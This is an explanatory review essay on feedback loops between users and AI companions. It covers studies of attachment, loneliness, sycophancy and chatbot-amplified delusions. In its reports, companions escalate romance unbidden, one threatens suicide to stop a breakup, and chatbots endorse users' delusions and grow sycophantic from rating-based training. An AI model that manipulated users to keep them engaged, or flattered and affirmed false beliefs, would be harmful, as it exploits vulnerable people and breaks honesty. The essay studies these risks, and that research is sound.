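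Several people described a companion that escalated first. One woman's relationship became romantic after her companion wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing and added a line thanking "my human partner". A man who hadn't yet started a romance with his companion set up a scene in which they slept in separate rooms, and the companion wrote that she had climbed into his bed. When another man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

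In the two-variable model, this is a constant push p on the companion's side:

m(next) = c·m + d·u + p

The push is there even when the user is calm and u is zero. Like grief or any other constant push on the user, it raises the level at which both sides settle without making the loop unstable. With the numbers from the first worked example (a = 0.8, b = 0.2, c = 0.7 and d = 0.2) and a push of 0.1, the user and the companion both settle at 1. If the companion pushed but didn't respond to the user, both would settle at about 0.33, so the gain triples the effect of the push.

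A companion that only amplified what the user brings would cool down when the user did. One woman told her companion that she disliked how it turned every subject to sex, but it carried on, replying that their relationship had already reached that stage. The companion may have been steering toward sex on its own, or it may have been continuing from earlier sexual messages, which were presumably still in the conversation or its memory. Starting again with an empty history would distinguish these explanations, because the behavior would persist only if the companion was steering on its own.

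In the most disturbing example, a woman tried to break up with her companion on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself. The companion became more intense as she became less involved, as if to keep her in the relationship, which is the reverse of amplification. The character's description may have contributed, since another user had based it on a mentally ill character from a book.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to retain users. Their examples are consistent with that, and one participant said arguments with her companion quickly used up her free messages, after which she had to pay. But Chen and Hiniker saw only the companions' messages, not the instructions or training behind them. A model trained on many romance novels might propose marriage at a playground without anyone at the company intending it. The participants also chose which chats to share,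 and some had already posted publicly about their relationships, so their 16 accounts don't establish how common any of this is.

### The value of being remembered

The same interviews contain evidence of amplification. One participant told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It answered that backing away protected her and was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgment more often. Others said their companions became better at validating them over time.

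But participants often said they valued something other than agreement. The woman whose companion praised her for giving up also said it would bring up a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel it cared. Another participant grew fond of her companion as it learned more about her and their conversations changed.

A model can, at least in principle, use its memory well without deferring to the user's beliefs. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested 100 questions where the stored notes were useful, such as a request that depended on a stated preference, and the median model failed on only 16.5% of them. A model's performance on these questions had little relation to how sycophantic it was on the others. Claude Opus 4.5 almost always used helpful notes correctly but deferred to stored beliefs in 87.5% of the difficult cases, whereas GPT-5.2 deferred least but missed more of the helpful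 notes. Filtering out risky memories can lower sycophancy, but it tends to remove useful ones too.

Kelley and Riedl's advice results are even more encouraging, because the personalized replies were both warmer and more questioning of the user. But Kelley and Riedl caution that real users may not notice the difference. Someone who reads a sympathetic, carefully hedged reply may think the companion agreed with them, even if a close reading would show that it didn't.

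## Do companions change their users over weeks and months?

An escalation loop requires the companion to affect the user as well as amplify what the user brings. The effect on the user, the gain b in the two-variable model, takes longer to measure because researchers can send a model the same message a thousand times in an afternoon but have to follow people day by day.

Studies of these changes also have to deal with self-selection, since lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion. Random assignment solves this problem. If chance decides who gets which chatbot, the groups should differ afterwards only because of the chatbots. How long a change lasts also matters, since an effect that has worn off by the next conversation gives the companion little to build on.

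### Setting the dose of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues controlled how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims feelings and personal experiences, confides in the user and shows interest in their life.

They could have told the model to be friendlier, but users can talk a model out of such instructions. They used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers. A steering vector v is another list of the same length, which the software adds to the model's own list h at one layer:

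h(new) = h + λ·v

To find the steering vector v, Kirk and colleagues used almost 16,000 training examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a more distant one. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely. The multiplier λ sets how much of v is added, and at λ = 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. When simulated users asked for a different style, strongly steered models changed by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on written instructions changed by about four points.

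The main trial used five doses, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5, with about 400 people on each. The participants were British adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and race. They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions a month later.

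Each person's dose stayed the same throughout, so the chatbot couldn't grow warmer as the user did. This isolates the companion's influence on the user. The real results were more complicated than those of the two-variable model, in which a user whose companion stays at a higher level rises for a while and then levels off.

### People liked it less and wanted it more

The table compares people on the two positive doses with people on the two negative ones. All differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

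| What participants reported | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| They felt understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with a relationship-seeking chatbot |
| They were sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with a relationship-seeking chatbot |
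| The chatbot was more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |

Relationship-seeking chatbots became less engaging with each session, while distant ones became more engaging. Conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot also improved people's mood slightly more, but this benefit shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues call these responses "liking". The desire to continue, which they call "wanting", did not fade in the same way. Participants with a relationship-seeking chatbot were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for how inclined they were at the start.

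When Kirk and colleagues looked at individuals, they found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more over the month while liking it less, which can be an early sign of dependence. A relationship-seeking chatbot produced about one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when they also discussed personal matters. Each person's classification depends on the trend in only four weekly ratings of sadness, so many classifications could be wrong. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

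Wanting the AI more didn't come with better wellbeing. After four weeks, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection, and the results nearly rule out average effects larger than 0.1 standard deviations. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

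The trial therefore shows that liking fades and that wanting can grow for at least four weeks. It doesn't show whether the wanting would have lasted after people stopped using the chatbot, because the final measurements came at the end of the last week. A single session had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. The steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, so some of the effects may have come from the model agreeing with users.

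### Too much warmth put people off

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and interest in future companionship all peaked at a dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may seem false to people.

This would slow a loop of growing affection. Beyond the peak, users respond less warmly as the companion gets warmer, so the user's gain becomes negative. But most current products are probably below that point. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same scale and found that the median model released in 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28. Relationship-seeking had also increased since 2023, by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

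Fading appeal could drive escalation. If users find a companion less engaging every week, a company that trains on their ratings may make it warmer to win them back. The trial suggests that added warmth would stop working somewhere above +0.5. But no participant's chatbot warmed gradually, and by the third month people might accept a degree of warmth that they would have found absurd on the first day.

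Participants' belief that AI systems really are conscious kept rising as the dose increased. Relationship-seeking raised this belief by 4.9 points on average after a month, but had no significant effect after a single session. Most participants still thought that AI is not conscious.

Giving the chatbot memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants noticed whether it remembered them, and those whose chatbot had memory saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory had no effect on how engaging they found it or on their wellbeing. This is some evidence against the idea that personalization alone makes people attached to a companion. But the steering vector kept the chatbot's warmth almost constant, so memory had little chance to make it warmer from week to week, which is how memory would contribute to escalation.

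### Sadness is not yet addiction

People can be sad to lose a chatbot without being addicted to it or attached to it in the psychological sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that people can form personally meaningful connections with them, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Instead, people's involvement varies widely.

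The trial by Kirk and colleagues fits this conclusion. It measured attachment mainly by agreement with one sentence about feeling sad, and it did not test whether anyone kept using a chatbot despite serious harm. But a lack of proof in 12 studies doesn't show that nobody is attached. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality.

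### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length with ChatGPT, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who joined, 981 completed the trial. Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or a free choice).

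The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that participants became slightly less lonely on average and that voice had some advantages over text. But every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season or a holiday, could have caused the drop in loneliness. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant effects of the experimental conditions. The trial is therefore weak evidence for any benefit or harm from a particular design.

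The first version also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after controlling for where they started on these measures. Participants chose how long to use it beyond the daily minimum, so self-selection could explain this. For example, someone whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more.

Participants' time spent changed little over the four weeks, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. However, most participants did roughly the minimum needed to complete a paid study, unlike Allan Brooks, who used ChatGPT heavily and by choice.

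Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 people who had chosen to use ChatGPT's voice mode heavily, for up to three months. They used software to detect signs of emotional involvement in the conversations, such as pet names or requests for support. For each user who was active on at least 14 days, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with each sign. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users showed a steady rise.

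One would expect this pattern if most loops settle and a few don't, but it has other explanations. People entered the group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users, so some of the later decline may have been a return to normal. In the rising group, OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model or something in the person's life caused the increase.

### Do companions relieve loneliness or add to it?

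Fortune (2026) describes a much larger experiment by the research network CESifo with 12,365 French adults. Half were randomly assigned to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The chatbot group ended the month lonelier. Random assignment makes self-selection an unlikely explanation, but a difference measured after one month may be temporary.

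Other trials found either no harm or a benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day with either a companion chatbot or word games. After 21 days, the researchers found no significant effect on social health, though a study of this size could easily miss a small one. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2026) found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week.

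These results may be compatible, because relief after one conversation is different from the effect of a month of them. Someone can feel better every evening after talking to a companion and still end the month lonelier if they would otherwise have called a friend. It also matters what the companion is compared with. In another preregistered experiment, texting with a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than talking to a supportive chatbot, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

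Loneliness and chatbot use could also increase each other. Folk and Dunn (2026) looked for both effects among more than 2,000 adults in four countries in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed these people four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

The answer depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt later. On the broader measure, the gain from chatbot use to loneliness could therefore be zero, in which case there is no loop. The study did not assign people to use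 chatbots, so some other change in their lives could explain even the first result.

### What people bring to a companion

Studies of established companion users show how strong self-selection can be. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

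Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of Character.AI users. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than the others, especially if they disclosed more about themselves. But people with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to seek companionship and to disclose more. The most revealing conversations often concerned emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Many of these people were probably struggling already, and a single survey can't show whether the chatbot made things worse, so the headline suggests more than the survey could establish.

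The link with disclosure was also fragile. It appeared when people chose companionship as their main purpose from a list, but not when researchers identified it from people's own descriptions of the relationship. More intensive use of chatbots in general was associated with higher wellbeing in the survey data, but not in the donated chats.

The same team then surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes patterns that "reinforce one another". People who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and disclosed more, and people who sought companionship at the start later used chatbots more intensively.

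However, persistent use isn't necessarily growing use. Other things being equal, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start was only 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later, which is closer to carry-over than to a runaway loop. About a quarter of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots. Greater disclosure at the start didn't predict more intensive use later, although one might expect it to if confiding in a companion drew people further in.

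The links to wellbeing were very small. Initial use predicted later wellbeing only through continued use, with a standardised effect of 0.02 to 0.03. Heavier users also spent less time with other people, which was associated with lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced that time or people who already had less company used chatbots more. Also, 63% of the original participants did not return, and the heaviest users were the least likely to. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the study may still have missed some of the people whose use was escalating.

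Users' expectations can transfer to a different chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 companion users and then asked 110 of them to talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week.

Over these weeks, the change was mainly in how people saw the chatbot. All of them already used companions, and their views of their own companion strongly predicted the views they formed of the new one. So a companion's apparent personality may depend partly on habits its user brings. In the two-variable model, such habits would raise the user's carry-over, and switching products might not remove them.

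Companions seem to help some people and harm others, possibly because they intensify whatever emotional state the user is already in. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew this conclusion in *The AI Amplifier Effect* after interviewing 30 people in romantic relationships with AI. It would help explain the conflicting results on loneliness. But the participants came from a community devoted to such relationships, and the interviews can't show what would have happened to them without the AI.

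Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are trying to find the point at which relationships with AI companions become harmful. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes how they are studying court documents from cases of alleged harm and conversations with simulated users. They have not yet reported any measurements of how companions change people. Court cases can show how an attachment developed, but they leave out everyone whose attachment ended without harm.

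### Can a chatbot make beliefs stronger?

Most of these studies measured feelings, but Brooks's case was about a belief. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people and AI can enlarge each other's small biases. In one experiment, people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more happy or more sad. They chose "sad" 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time, because favouring the more common answer is an easy way to predict inconsistent judgements.

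New participants then saw the algorithm's answers and became more likely to choose "sad" themselves. They shifted more than people who saw answers from other humans. The experiment found influence in both directions, with the AI amplifying the bias it received. But it didn't retrain the algorithm on the people it had changed. The two groups were also different people, with no personal stake in the answers. It's unclear whether the bias would last outside the task or keep growing with further rounds.

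Conversations about politics give a more reassuring result. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's stated views in personalized conversations. Attempts to weaken views made people less confident for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. However, people who already hold a firm view may have little room to become more confident, so the result may not apply to someone like Brooks, who started with a question about pi.

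A sycophantic companion may also influence users more than an AI instructed to talk about housing or immigration, because it praises and extends ideas they already care about. An ethics board would probably not approve a trial that tried to strengthen a delusion this way, so the evidence on such cases comes mostly from the chat logs of people who have already had such delusions.

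## Do real conversations show each side pulling the other along?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyses 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had delusional episodes while using chatbots. The Stanford-led study tested whether the chatbots only echoed their users or also moved them further into the delusion. If they did move users further, that would support a two-way loop of the kind that Dohnány and colleagues had proposed on theoretical grounds.

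### What the logs contain

A companion study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), describes the people and their conversations. Many came to the study through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred others. One person began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another believed they had found a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Where the logs show which model was used, it was usually GPT-4o.

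Users and chatbots often both became more affectionate. When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within its next three messages were 7.4 times their usual level. After a romantic message from either side, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. But these patterns could arise without either side influencing the other. A devoted user might send romantic messages and stay longer however the chatbot answered, and in a romantic role-play most messages on both sides are romantic.

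The researchers couldn't read every message, so they had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label them. A message counted as endorsing a delusion if it seemed to express sincere belief in something impossible or extremely implausible, which excluded fiction and jokes. Moore and colleagues checked each label on 20 messages. Gemini had flagged 12 user messages and 12 chatbot messages as delusional, and human raters agreed on 8 and 9 of them, respectively. The raters also found two delusional user messages and two delusional chatbot messages that Gemini had missed. They agreed only moderately with one another.

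Some other labels were less reliable. The raters confirmed only three of the ten messages that Gemini had flagged as encouraging violence, so the study's finding that chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases is very uncertain. The labels for a chatbot's romantic interest and its claims to be sentient were much more reliable.

By these labels, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a user's delusion, almost twice the 15.3% of users' messages that did.

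### Four pathways of influence

Mehta and colleagues treat each delusional message as a push that makes later ones more likely and then fades. There are four pathways: from person to chatbot, from chatbot to person, and from each side to its own later messages. For each pathway, a running total z tracks how much influence remains:

z(next) = e^(−λ) · (z + u)

Here u is the number of new delusional messages from the source, and λ determines how quickly their influence fades. The total moves forward one step each time the side at the receiving end sends a message. The equation for the person's next message is then

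log-odds of a delusion = α + β₁·z(chatbot to person) + β₂·z(person to self),

and the chatbot's equation has the same form. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.69 doubles the odds. The number α is the starting level when there have been no recent delusional messages, and each β is the strength of a pathway.

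A message's influence fades by one step before it reaches the next message, so its first effect is β·e^(−λ), which is smaller than β. If the source sends a delusional message every turn, the remaining influence of earlier messages adds to that of each new one, and the total approaches 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) times the first effect.

| Pathway | Strength β | Half-life (turns) | First effect (log-odds) | Limit of stacking | Average influence (log-odds) |
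|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.3 times | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 1.7 times | 0.38 |
| Person to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 4.0 times | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.2 times | 1.09 |

People's delusional messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. With the average values, a chatbot endorses a delusion in about 7% of its messages when there are no recent delusional messages. One delusional message from the user raises that to about 21% for the next reply. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the person's chance of sending one from about 5% to 8%.

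The chatbot's influence on the person fades more slowly than the person's influence on the chatbot, but it still loses half its strength in less than one turn. By the third turn it is the larger of the two, though both are small by then. Over all later turns combined, a single message from the person still affects the chatbot more than one from the chatbot affects the person. The chatbots' average influence on people was higher mainly because they sent many more delusional messages, and the margins of error for the two averages overlap.

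The chatbots' influence on themselves was by far the largest. In about a quarter of their messages, their own earlier messages had raised the odds of a delusion by a factor of at least 7.4. This fits with other models going along with Allan Brooks's theory after reading parts of his transcript. Making a chatbot less eager to agree with its user may therefore not be enough, because it could still agree with its own earlier messages.

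Some of this self-influence may come from the user, though. A user can ask for more delusional content with a message that contains none, such as "go on" or "write the next part." The model would then attribute the delusional reply to the chatbot's earlier messages instead of the user's request.

### Would these loops settle?

Mehta and colleagues don't calculate whether influence outweighs forgetting in these conversations, but their average values allow a rough estimate if one replaces individual messages with the average frequency of delusions. In this estimate, the conversation settles at a single level, with delusions in about 12% of the chatbot's messages and 6% of the person's, and it returns to that level after a burst of delusions.

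However, the 19 pairs differed a great deal. If the chatbot's starting level and its influence on itself are each one standard deviation above average, the same calculation predicts that it would endorse delusions in almost every message, while about 17% of the person's messages would be delusional. The chatbot would reach that level even if the person had no influence on it, so its influence on itself would explain the result, rather than mutual escalation. The estimate ignores chance runs of delusional messages, which could make a burst last longer.

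The person's own history matters too. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in every message. By the average values, someone who hasn't endorsed it has about an 11% chance of doing so in their next message, while someone who has endorsed it all along has about a 72% chance. In this model, a person's own endorsements raise the chance of another one much more than the chatbot's endorsements raise the chance of a first one.

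### The same question with ordinary users

These 19 people are the worst cases, so it helps to look for the same two-way influence in people who aren't in crisis. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. They did this four times, once each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. The session took 52 minutes on average.

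One model was an ordinary version of Llama, Meta's freely available language model. The researchers had trained a second on everyone's pooled earlier ratings. A third had the same training plus an embedding for each person, a small block of learned numbers like the one in COPE. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the user, as many commercial products do.

On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled model 4.3 points above ordinary Llama and the individually tailored one 5.8 points above it. Individual tailoring therefore added only about 1.5 points over training on other people's ratings. The model with the written description came last, partly because its replies were the shortest.

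Training on ratings also changed how the models behaved. Another language model scored the conversations from 1 to 10, and the two trained models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking than the two untrained ones. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after adjusting for length, although they liked specific, detailed answers more. Individual tailoring again added little. It raised sycophancy by 0.08 points per turn, after adjusting for the preceding messages, and had no clear effect on relationship-seeking.

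So most of the extra flattery came from what people in general reward. Other kinds of personalization could still increase sycophancy. The model that read a description was the least sycophantic of the four, but matching profiles raised undue agreement in every model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested. The short replies may partly explain that difference, because longer replies tended to score higher on sycophancy.

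Kirk and colleagues then looked for influence from one turn to the next. They took conversations with the two trained models, kept those where the user sent at least three messages, and scored every message on both traits. For users, sycophancy meant praising the assistant and agreeing with it too readily. They predicted each side's score from its own previous score and the other side's latest score, which gives estimates of all four numbers in the two-variable model. The table also includes users simulated by GPT-4o from the participants' profiles.

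| Trait and type of user | User's carry-over (a) | Model's effect on user (b) | Model's carry-over (c) | User's effect on model (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, real people | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Sycophancy, simulated users | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| Relationship-seeking, real people | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Relationship-seeking, simulated users | 0.58 | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.64 | −0.08 |

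In conversations with real people, each side pulled the other along, but only weakly, and the effects faded quickly on both sides. For sycophancy, the forgetting product (1−a)(1−c) is about 0.51 and the influence product b·d is about 0.009, so a lasting rise on one side comes back through the other at less than 2% of its size. For relationship-seeking, the figure is just under 3%. A brief disturbance in either trait shrinks by at least half every turn.

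Consistent with this, people were no more sycophantic or relationship-seeking with one of the four models than with another. By the estimates in the table, a model half a point more sycophantic would raise its user's score by only about 0.03 points, so a visible difference would have been surprising. Using all four models at once may also have obscured any difference between them.

These results don't show that companions in general are this stable. Nine in ten users had the lowest possible score for sycophancy, so the estimates describe people who had barely moved. As in the threshold example, there could be a second resting state that calm conversations never reach. Praising an assistant is also very different from believing that one has discovered a new physics.

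### Simulated users escalate differently

Testing only simulated users would have exaggerated the escalation. They were highly sycophantic from their first response to the model and became more so, while real people's sycophancy rose only gradually. Over whole conversations, simulated users averaged 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy, compared with 1.2 for real people, and 4.4 for relationship-seeking, compared with 2.2.

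The simulated conversations did not show mutual escalation. The model became more sycophantic when a real person did, but when a simulated user did, it became less sycophantic in its next reply, which is negative feedback. The simulated users' relationship-seeking escalated, but it depended mostly on their own earlier messages and hardly on the model's.

The models were also 0.41 points more sycophantic with simulated users than with people, a difference nearly as large as the effect of the training. The simulated users wrote polished, wordy messages and favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income, whereas people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Real people's conversations varied most when they were about emotional wellbeing, but the simulated conversations on that subject were still very similar to one another.

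Simulated users put the four models in the right order overall but were much worse at representing individuals. After holding their own conversations, they picked the matching person's favourite model 32% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They also ranked the first model listed as best in 45% of trials and the last in only 7%, although the order was random. Kirk and colleagues used a fairly simple method, giving a general model a profile and having it play that person, and newer simulators may do better.

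### Did the chatbots cause any of this?

*PRISM-X* shows weak two-way influence in ordinary conversations, so the case for strong influence rests on the 19 logs. To test that case, Mehta and colleagues refitted their model without the pathway from chatbot to person. The reduced model represents the rival account, that the delusion would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot said. They trace this account to a 2025 case report by Pierre and colleagues.

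The reduced model fitted much worse. The usual statistic for comparing two such models was 2,988, whereas chance alone would typically produce a value of about 3. But with so many messages, even a small improvement per message produces a large value. On average across the 180,921 messages that people sent, the extra pathway increased the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did by about 0.8%. This improvement was small largely because most messages were easy to predict, since 85% of them contained no delusion.

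Better prediction doesn't prove influence, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. The chatbot's reply may only be a second indication of what the person already believes. Suppose someone hints at a delusion and Gemini labels the message harmless. The chatbot's reply makes the delusion explicit, and the person's next message is openly delusional. In the model, this would look like the chatbot's influence, even if the person already held the belief and was about to state it anyway.

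Gemini's errors could have a similar effect. It labelled each message after reading the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made it more likely to flag the user's next message. Random errors would usually hide influence, but these could create the appearance of it, particularly over the one or two turns in which the two sides seemed to affect each other most.

The sample is another problem. Participants volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the data don't show what happens when someone raises a strange idea and the conversation moves on. One person supplied 31% of the messages, and two supplied almost half. In the model, the strength of each pathway varies between people, but influence fades at the same speed for everyone, so the estimated speeds may largely reflect the heaviest users.

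Psychiatric history offers a different reason for doubt, as Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*: people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) gives the example of James Tilly Matthews, the subject of an account published in 1810, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. The content of delusions changes with the surrounding culture, but their basic forms, such as persecution or grandeur, stay the same.

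This is a good argument against treating a delusion about a chatbot as evidence that the chatbot caused it. It is a weaker argument that chatbots make no difference, because the air loom never answered Matthews. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* makes this distinction, pointing out that a chatbot can mirror a person's feelings and supply a story that confirms their fears. Carlbring and Andersson also accept that sycophancy may reinforce psychotic thinking.

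Nielsen and Osler add that if chatbots alone could produce psychosis, there should be many more cases, given how many people use them. They think it more likely that chatbots aggravate existing problems, and that people who are already vulnerable may seek out more intense use. The low number of cases is evidence against a large effect on most users, but not against a large effect on a small susceptible group.

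Their most interesting suggestion is that many of the cases in the press resemble acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear suddenly, last for days or weeks and then clear up, often without an obvious trigger. Such an illness would by itself produce a steep rise and fall in a chat log. They offer this as a hypothesis, since nobody has diagnosed most of the people concerned.

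The two accounts can both be partly right. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, it is equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse. The vulnerability corresponds to the outside push in the two-variable model. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* lists four roles a chatbot might play: setting off symptoms, amplifying early ones, helping to write the harmful story, or being the subject of the delusion, which is the only role that requires no influence from the chatbot.

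Research has done little to separate these roles. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on invented cases. The logs are better evidence, and they make it likely that chatbots contributed something in these 19 cases. How much they contributed remains uncertain without an experiment that varies the chatbots' replies.

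### What months of personalization might add

Neither study measures continuous personalization. *PRISM-X* comes close because one of its models had learned from each person's own ratings, but that learning used ratings from 2023 and stopped before the session. During the session, the model adapted only to the text of the current conversation, as any chatbot does. The small benefit of tailoring is therefore weak evidence about a companion that keeps updating as its user changes. The session also lasted under an hour, which is too short for slow changes to build up.

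The 19 logs cover long periods, with the dated ones spanning between 346 and 1,006 days. But Mehta and colleagues reset all remaining influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so their model has no carry-over between chats, which is where stored memory would act. If a chatbot brought up yesterday's theory in a new chat, this would count in the model as part of the chatbot's general starting level. The model's values for each person also stay fixed for the whole log, so it can't show whether the chatbot became more responsive to the person over the months, or the person to the chatbot.

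Researchers could use the same logs to take a first look at this. Many of the logs probably span April 2025, when OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory, so researchers could check whether new conversations began at a more delusional level afterwards. But they would have trouble isolating the effect of memory, because OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in the same month.

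## What do simulated conversations add, and how far can they be trusted?

Chat logs show only one course of events for each person. In a simulation, researchers can restart the same user from the same point, change one thing, such as how readily the chatbot agrees, and compare the outcomes. They can repeat this thousands of times without putting anyone at risk. But they have to decide how the simulated user thinks, and the results may depend more on that decision than on the chatbot.

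### A perfect reasoner and a flattering bot

The simplest simulated user is an equation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a flattering chatbot could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Their user wants to know which of two statements is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

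1. The user voices one of the two opinions, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure of a statement, she voices it 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence from the world.
3. The bot makes one claim about the evidence. In a share π of rounds, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
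4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes's rule, the mathematically correct way to respond to evidence of known strength. She assumes that the bot is always impartial.

The evidence is weak. Each piece points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5, and these chances would be reversed if the falsehood were true. A piece of evidence for the falsehood is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true as if it is not (3/5 divided by 2/5), so by Bayes's rule each such piece multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5.

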